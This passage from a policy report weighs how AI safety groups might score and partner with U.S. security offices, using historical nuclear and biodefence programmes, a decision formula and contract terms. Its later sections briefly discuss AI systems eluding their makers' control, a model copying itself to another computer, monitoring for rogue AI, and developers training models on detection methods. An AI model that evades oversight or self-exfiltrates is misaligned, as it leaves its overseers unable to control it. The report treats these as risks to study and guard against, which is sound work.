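The tests got Vela and Nunn–Lugar right only because they were applied to individual programmes rather than to the whole department. Both programmes belonged to the Pentagon, which would have scored −1 on tasking, so a safety group that avoided the Pentagon would have stayed away from two of its most useful programmes. The tests failed more seriously on the weapons laboratories, where they gave the wrong result even when applied to individual offices.

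The tasking score failed in a different way for biodefence. It was right about the programme's official purpose but did not predict how the programme would look to outsiders, who can't tell from written orders that secret work is defensive.

The tests also failed to predict how long good work would last. Vela's 1959 orders made it look like a small research project that its superiors could end at any time.

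### What the tests left out

Five other factors help to explain these results:

| Factor | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A protected budget | Nunn–Lugar, once it had its own appropriation | AEC safety research, which lost money to breeders |
| A sponsor in Congress | Nunn–Lugar; the weapon locks | The secret biodefence projects, which had no public champion |
| Technical independence | The consultants who examined the locks | The AEC's safety panel, which could only advise |
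| A treaty to serve | Vela; Nunn–Lugar | Biodefence, whose treaty had no means of verification |
| Results that people can count | The locks; Nunn–Lugar | AEC reactor safety |

Nunn–Lugar shows why the source of the money matters. At first, Congress only allowed the Pentagon to move funds from its other programmes, which gave everyone running those programmes a reason to object. Spending became easier after Congress began to fund the work directly.

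A sponsor's goals matter as much as its power, because a sponsor can also push an office in the wrong direction. The Joint Committee that promoted the locks also pressed the AEC to build reactors faster. In 1956 two of its members proposed a bill for the AEC to build six pilot plants. Supporters argued that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, but the bill failed narrowly.

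Technical independence means having experts who can disagree with the office and make their disagreement known. The AEC's safety panel had the expertise in 1956 but couldn't publish its doubts. In 1957 Congress made the panel a statutory body and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. The Senate committee applied the same idea in 1974 when it insisted that the new nuclear regulator have its own safety research staff. The original bill would have left the regulator to rely on outside contractors or the development agency's researchers.

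Vela began before its treaty existed, but the negotiations gave the programme a purpose that several governments shared. A treaty can also outlast the officials who started a programme, and it gives governments a reason to share some of their results.

The last factor follows from the multitask model. Kennedy could ask how many weapons had locks, and the Pentagon could publish the number of silos it had eliminated. Reactor safety was harder to measure. Walker writes that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors. A safety group might help an office more by giving it a good measure of harm avoided than by arguing for a better mission statement.

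### Why the results give no accuracy rate

Four of the six predictions were correct, one was partly correct and one was wrong. Someone tossing a coin would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time, so the score would prove little even if the cases were a random sample.

The past cases aren't a representative sample. They are famous programmes with good records, and Vela and Nunn–Lugar are famous largely because they worked. A defensive programme that a department quietly closed after two years would have left historians much less to study. Secret programmes are missing unless someone exposed them, as happened with the biodefence projects. All the cases are American and concern nuclear or biological weapons or nuclear power. Governments dominated most of that work, whereas private companies lead in AI.

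The AEC isn't an independent check either, because its history helped shape the first test, and a theory usually fits the cases that inspired it. Biber's work on agencies with conflicting goals supports that test, and the AEC's split is a standard example of a remedy for such conflicts.

Hindsight can affect the scores too. The 1954 law told the AEC to protect public health, and the commissioners could refuse a permit, so someone scoring the agency that year might reasonably have given it a 0 on tasking. The −1 is easier to justify if you know what happened near Detroit two years later. Hindsight can also affect the list of missing factors, because once you know which programmes succeeded, you can always find something they had in common.

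A fairer trial would start with a rule for choosing cases, such as every security office that Congress created in a given decade. One group would score the offices from their founding documents, with names and later events removed, while another group recorded what the offices later did, without seeing the scores. The offices scored in 2026 could serve as a second trial if somebody keeps the dated scores and compares them with what the offices have done by, say, 2030.

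## Deciding whether and how to work with an office

Before a safety group can decide which offices to approach or what to offer them, it needs a rule for combining the three scores in the table. Different rules can favour different offices.

### Adding, vetoing and weighting

The simplest rule is to add the scores, which gives each office a total between −3 and +3, but this lets a good score on one test make up for a bad score on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which advises British officials, warns about this. One remedy it suggests is to set an absolute minimum for each criterion and drop any option that falls below it.

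A veto on the first test works this way, because it excludes every office that scores −1 on tasking. In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), a car buyer's scoring model rates three cars as good, but one of them takes 29.6 seconds to accelerate. The buyer can set a limit of 29.5 seconds, which rules that car out whatever its other merits. But the buyer sets the limit after seeing the results, and a safety group could do the same to get rid of an office it dislikes. The group should therefore choose its veto before it scores any office.

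The third rule gives more weight to better evidence. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025) describes the usual weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a constant before adding the scores together. Here the constant could be 1 for grade A evidence, ½ for grade B and ¼ for grade C.

Three invented offices show how much the choice of rule matters:

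- The Rollout Office has a published strategy of spreading AI through the armed forces. It also inspects private data centres, and by law its leaders answer for preventing accidents.
- The New Lab exists mainly in press releases, which promise that it will test models for dangerous abilities.
- The Patch Centre has a statute and a budget for fixing flaws in government software, but its director says in speeches that the goal is to beat China.

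| Office | Tasking | Measure of success | Frontier compute | Added | Added, with veto | Weighted | Weighted, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout Office | −1 (B) | +1 (A) | +1 (A) | 1 | Out | 1.5 | Out |
| New Lab | +1 (C) | +1 (C) | 0 (C) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch Centre | +1 (A) | −1 (C) | 0 (A) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Adding the scores puts the New Lab first, though there is no sign that it has tested anything. Weighting them by strength of evidence puts the Rollout Office first, partly because weak evidence shrinks penalties as well as bonuses. If the evidence for its −1 were grade A, its total would be 1 instead of 1.5, so an office can improve its weighted total by hiding evidence of its worst side. Combining the veto with the weights puts the Patch Centre first. But the Patch Centre leads the New Lab only if grade C evidence counts for less than a third as much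 as grade A, so a scorer should try several sets of weights.

It is best to apply the veto before comparing the offices. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) shows that when a method scores options relative to one another, the extreme values of an option that fails the veto can change the ranking of the rest. The fixed scale here avoids that problem, but people can still overrate a mediocre office when they compare it with a terrible one.

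Adding up the scores is good enough for deciding which offices to follow in the news, because a mistake there wastes only a few hours. The weighted total is most useful for showing where to look for more evidence. For instance, the New Lab's fall from 2 to 0.5 is a reason to find out whether it has any staff. Before a group gives an office something it can't easily take back, it should use the veto and then the weights.

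Eight of the real offices scored so far are not vetoed: CISA, the Pentagon's operational test office, SABER, the NSA's cybersecurity centre and its AI Security Center, the NNSA's nuclear-risk testers, CAISSI and BIS. BIS and the nuclear-risk testers have the same weighted total, 1.5, but BIS controls chip exports and measures itself against China, while the testers do neither. A group should therefore keep the three scores next to the total.

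The veto would also have excluded the AEC's weapons laboratories, which developed the locks on nuclear weapons. It should therefore rule out only partnerships that could easily speed up AI development or deployment, not all contact with an office.

### Six forms of partnership

The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Form | How it could add speed | How easily | What the partner can take back |
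|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | A safety method also makes models more useful | Not easily | Nothing |
| Advice | Officials cite the adviser's approval to win a deployment | Not easily | Future advice |
| Seconded staff | Managers move them to deployment work | Fairly easily | The staff |
| Testing tools | Developers train models on the tests | Fairly easily | Little, once the office has a copy |
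| Model access | The office uses the model in its operations | Easily | Access, if the partner runs the model |
| Joint development | The product is a new capability | Very easily | Only future work |

Public research gives no office a special advantage, because rivals and critics can read it too. Advice is also fairly safe, but officials can ignore it or stop asking for it. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the government has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts since President Trump took office. Seconded staff have more influence on daily work, but their managers can reassign them. For instance, a researcher on loan to CAISSI could have lost their supervisor in the planned move to the White House that Reuters reported.

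Testing tools are harder to judge because the same measurement can serve opposite purposes. A test that counts how often a model refuses orders could help an office find dangerous orders the model accepts, or help it get a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told people hours later to disregard that answer. Until the government publishes the final text, outsiders can't be sure whether it includes that wording.

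Joint development carries the most risk because its purpose is to produce something new for the office to use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examines more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other, so what a company learns about making its models safer could end up in a weapons project.

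### Comparing the safety gain with the added speed

British government policy allows officials to use this kind of scoring only for the long list of options in a spending decision. For the shortlist, they have to compare costs with benefits or effectiveness. A safety group can do something similar. Once the scores have produced a few candidates, it can go ahead with a partnership if:

*p* × *G* > *q* × *L*

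Here *p* is the chance that the partnership produces a safety gain, and *G* is the size of that gain. The chance that the partnership speeds up the AI race is *q*, and *L* is the size of the resulting harm. *G* and *L* must be measured in the same unit.

Suppose a group is considering giving the Patch Centre a testing tool, and it measures gains and harms in years of a safety researcher's work. It estimates a 30% chance of a gain worth 10 years and a 10% chance of a harm worth 20. The expected gain is 3 years and the expected harm is 2, so the partnership looks worthwhile. The partnership would break even if *q*, the chance of harm, were 15%, because 15% of 20 is 3.

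If the group's estimate of *q* ranges from 5% to 20%, the calculation doesn't settle whether to go ahead. But the group might be able to change the offer by keeping the tool on its own computers, running the tests there and giving the Patch Centre only the results. If that cut *q* to 5%, the expected harm would fall to 1 year. The group should also count its own researchers' time. In the original example, a project that took one researcher a year would cancel out the net gain.

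Both probabilities should measure what the partnership changes. If a contractor would sell the Patch Centre an equally good tool next month, the group's tool adds little safety or speed.

The three scores can guide these estimates but can't supply them. A pacing benchmark is a reason to raise *q*, because the office's leaders gain from speed. An operator of frontier compute is a reason to raise *L*, because it could apply what it learns to a very capable model. It also matters who makes the estimates. The British guide says that experts who judge how well an option performs shouldn't express preferences in that role, so a researcher who hopes for the job at the Patch Centre shouldn't estimate *p*.

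The rule is least useful for very large harms. If *L* were 2,000 years instead of 20, the break-even *q* would be 0.15%, and nobody can estimate the behaviour of a government office that precisely. In that case the group should choose a form of partnership that makes the large harm impossible, or decline.

### Terms worth asking for

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said of the Anthropic dispute that how the government gets involved, and on what terms, matters as much as whether it does. The same applies to smaller partnerships. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is a useful example because it quotes some terms of the company's deal, which was reached on the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

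**Publication rights.** The group should be able to publish its methods and main findings after a security review with a fixed deadline. The office could remove specific classified details but not block the whole report. ABC News points out that the government shares its car crash-test data with the public, so official safety testing doesn't have to be secret.

The agreement should limit the work to a stated purpose, naming the danger it is meant to reduce and the offices that may use the results. OpenAI says that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. Its limit on weapons is looser, because its Pentagon contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that later changes to those rules won't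 weaken the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. A safety group could ask for its own limits to be fixed in the same way, to protect them against a change of leadership.

OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. A safety group's **exit clause** should let it leave without proving a breach, since the proof might be classified, and say publicly that it has left. A group that leaves still can't take back a tool the office has already copied. OpenAI's arrangement handles this better than a promise would, because the company runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards instead of handing them over.

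The partnership should come up for review after six months or a year, and end unless both sides renew it. Otherwise, the group has to find a reason to quit while its staff are enjoying their access.

A small group may not get all of these terms. Publication rights matter most because they let outsiders check whether the office is following the other terms.

### Signs that an office needs a new score

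Some changes should prompt a new score before the review date. A new name is the weakest of these, since an office can change its name without changing its work, but comparing the old and new mission statements takes only an hour.

A new reporting line is more serious, even if the office's orders stay the same. In 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported the following June that the change was affecting the research. When an AI office starts reporting to someone new, the scorer should find out what that person is accountable for and whether they can suppress a finding.

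When an office stops publishing, the scorer should first lower the grade of its evidence and then ask who ordered the halt. CAISSI showed all three signs within six months. The first was the halt that *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June.

The fourth sign is that the office changes how it measures success, for instance by counting models tested instead of problems fixed. The change may appear first in a budget table or a director's testimony. The scorer should then redo the second test, and also the first if leaders are now judged by how much AI they deploy.

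### "They will deploy AI anyway"

Some people would drop the veto because they think safety advocates should work where the power is, including in fielding offices. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet, all affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in detail for closer integration between AI companies and national security agencies.

They argue that American defence plans assume science will advance at its old pace. A new class of missile submarine, for example, takes more than a decade to build and is meant to serve until late in this century. AI has already made that assumption false in some fields. They calculate that at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

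AI also makes it cheap to search for new weapons and weaknesses. By their estimate, a team of experts might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could produce and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. If answers are easy to check, only one of the thousand has to work. They conclude that the United States can't know what its rivals might find unless it searches on a similar scale, so they want an "AI Factory for Defense Science" with enough computing power to run many agents at the national laboratories.

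Generous and colleagues also make some proposals that come from AI safety. They take seriously the possibility of a rogue AI that humans can't control or deter with threats. They recommend monitoring for one, studying such systems on a machine with no outside connections, and preparing teams to respond. They also warn that developers are training AI on the methods people use to detect its bad behaviour. A safety group that refused to work with the weapons laboratories would have no part in this work.

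The Pentagon's recent conduct supports the view that it will deploy AI with or without safety advocates. At the end of August 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT to its AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described how the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic in its classified work after their dispute. If the most careful people stay away, less careful people will supply the models and the advice.

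This is a good argument that abstaining won't stop deployment, but it doesn't show that joining will make deployment safer. If the Pentagon can replace one of the world's leading AI developers within months, it can replace a safety adviser even more easily. Under the rule above, being replaceable lowers *p* as well as *q*. Joining makes sense only if the group has something the office needs and can't easily get elsewhere, as the NNSA did when its weapons experts worked with Anthropic.

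The Los Alamos proposals also show how safety work can get mixed up with a race. The AI factory would use the same machines to look for threats and to develop new military capabilities. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing many different means of attack so that no rival could disable them all, and acknowledge that this could invite "a destabilizing arms race". They call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are running similar searches or soon will be. They may be right, but a similar guess about Soviet missiles helped start a dozen weapons programmes.

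A safety group could help with the isolated machine for studying rogue AI, ideally in a unit with its own budget, and decline to work on the factory. More generally, it could make an exception to the veto when its work would limit what an office can do with AI, as the locks limited what could be done with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, public research is enough, because a fielding office can use it without a partnership.

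### "Any partnership lends safety language to the military"

The opposite objection is that even a careful partnership does harm, because it lets the armed forces describe risky systems as safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) provides the best argument for staying away, although it doesn't tell safety groups to do so.

They start from how engineers handle safety in nuclear plants and aircraft. Society first decides how much risk it will accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays within the limit in a particular use. They present the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that regulators can examine. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk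 but let others decide how much is acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and safety organisations have kept terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed their meaning. Some developers use a safety case to set the target it is supposed to meet. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but in AI it often means looking for harmful answers from a chatbot. General benchmarks replace tests for a specific use, whereas aviation regulators would never certify "vehicles" in general. An officer who reads that a model has passed red-teaming and has a safety case may believe that it meets the old standards.

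They point to the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models. It chose to test broad capabilities, and its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They fear that lower standards could spread to power stations and policing, because civilian and military standards influence each other. On this view, a safety group that supplies the tests also helps justify the lower standards.

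The two kinds of standard do differ. Engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The strictest of the four grades allows at most one failure in 10,000 times, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. The 5.2% miss rate of Anthropic's nuclear classifier in preliminary tests would put it in the loosest grade. The classifier was still a useful addition to Claude's safeguards, but an official who simply called Claude "safe" on nuclear questions would be misleading people.

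The best response is to control what the office can claim. A safety group can insist that the office report each result with the system tested, its use, its failure rate and the limit that somebody with authority has accepted. It can also refuse to let the office present the group's work as proof that a model is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves want the armed forces to preserve their established testing standards. The Pentagon's operational test office applies such standards and has lost half its staff, so helping it would serve Khlaaf and Myers West's aims better than staying away.

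Their paper is less convincing when it treats loss of control as speculative. ABC News reports that President Trump's voluntary safety pact with developers followed alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. Testing a model only for its intended use could miss this danger, because a model might do its assigned job well and still copy itself to another computer. Offices therefore need to test a model's general abilities as well as its performance in its intended use.

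The objection is strongest when an office refuses to grant publication rights. A group that can't publish can't correct an official who exaggerates its findings, so it should decline the partnership no matter how well the office scores.
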